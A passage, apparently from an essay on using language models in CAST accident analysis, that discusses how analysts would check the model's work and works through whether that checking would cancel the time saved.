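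It is also unclear how well people would check the model's work. Fujiwara points out that studies of language models in accident analysis usually measure how accurately the model classifies factors, and so treat analysts as mere recipients of its output. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) applied STPA to the risks of using language models in safety engineering. They recommend validation practices and training for engineers, but say that both still need testing in real work.

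Checking the model's work could also use up much of the time saved. In the 160-hour analysis assumed earlier, interviews take 24 hours. If a model halved the other 136 hours and the analyst spent 20 hours checking its work, the total would be 112 hours, a saving of 30%. If checking took 68 hours, there would be no saving. Nobody seems to have measured how much time a model saves in CAST or how long checking its work takes. A company could measure both with an incident it has already analysed but never published, so that the answers could not have been in the model's training data.
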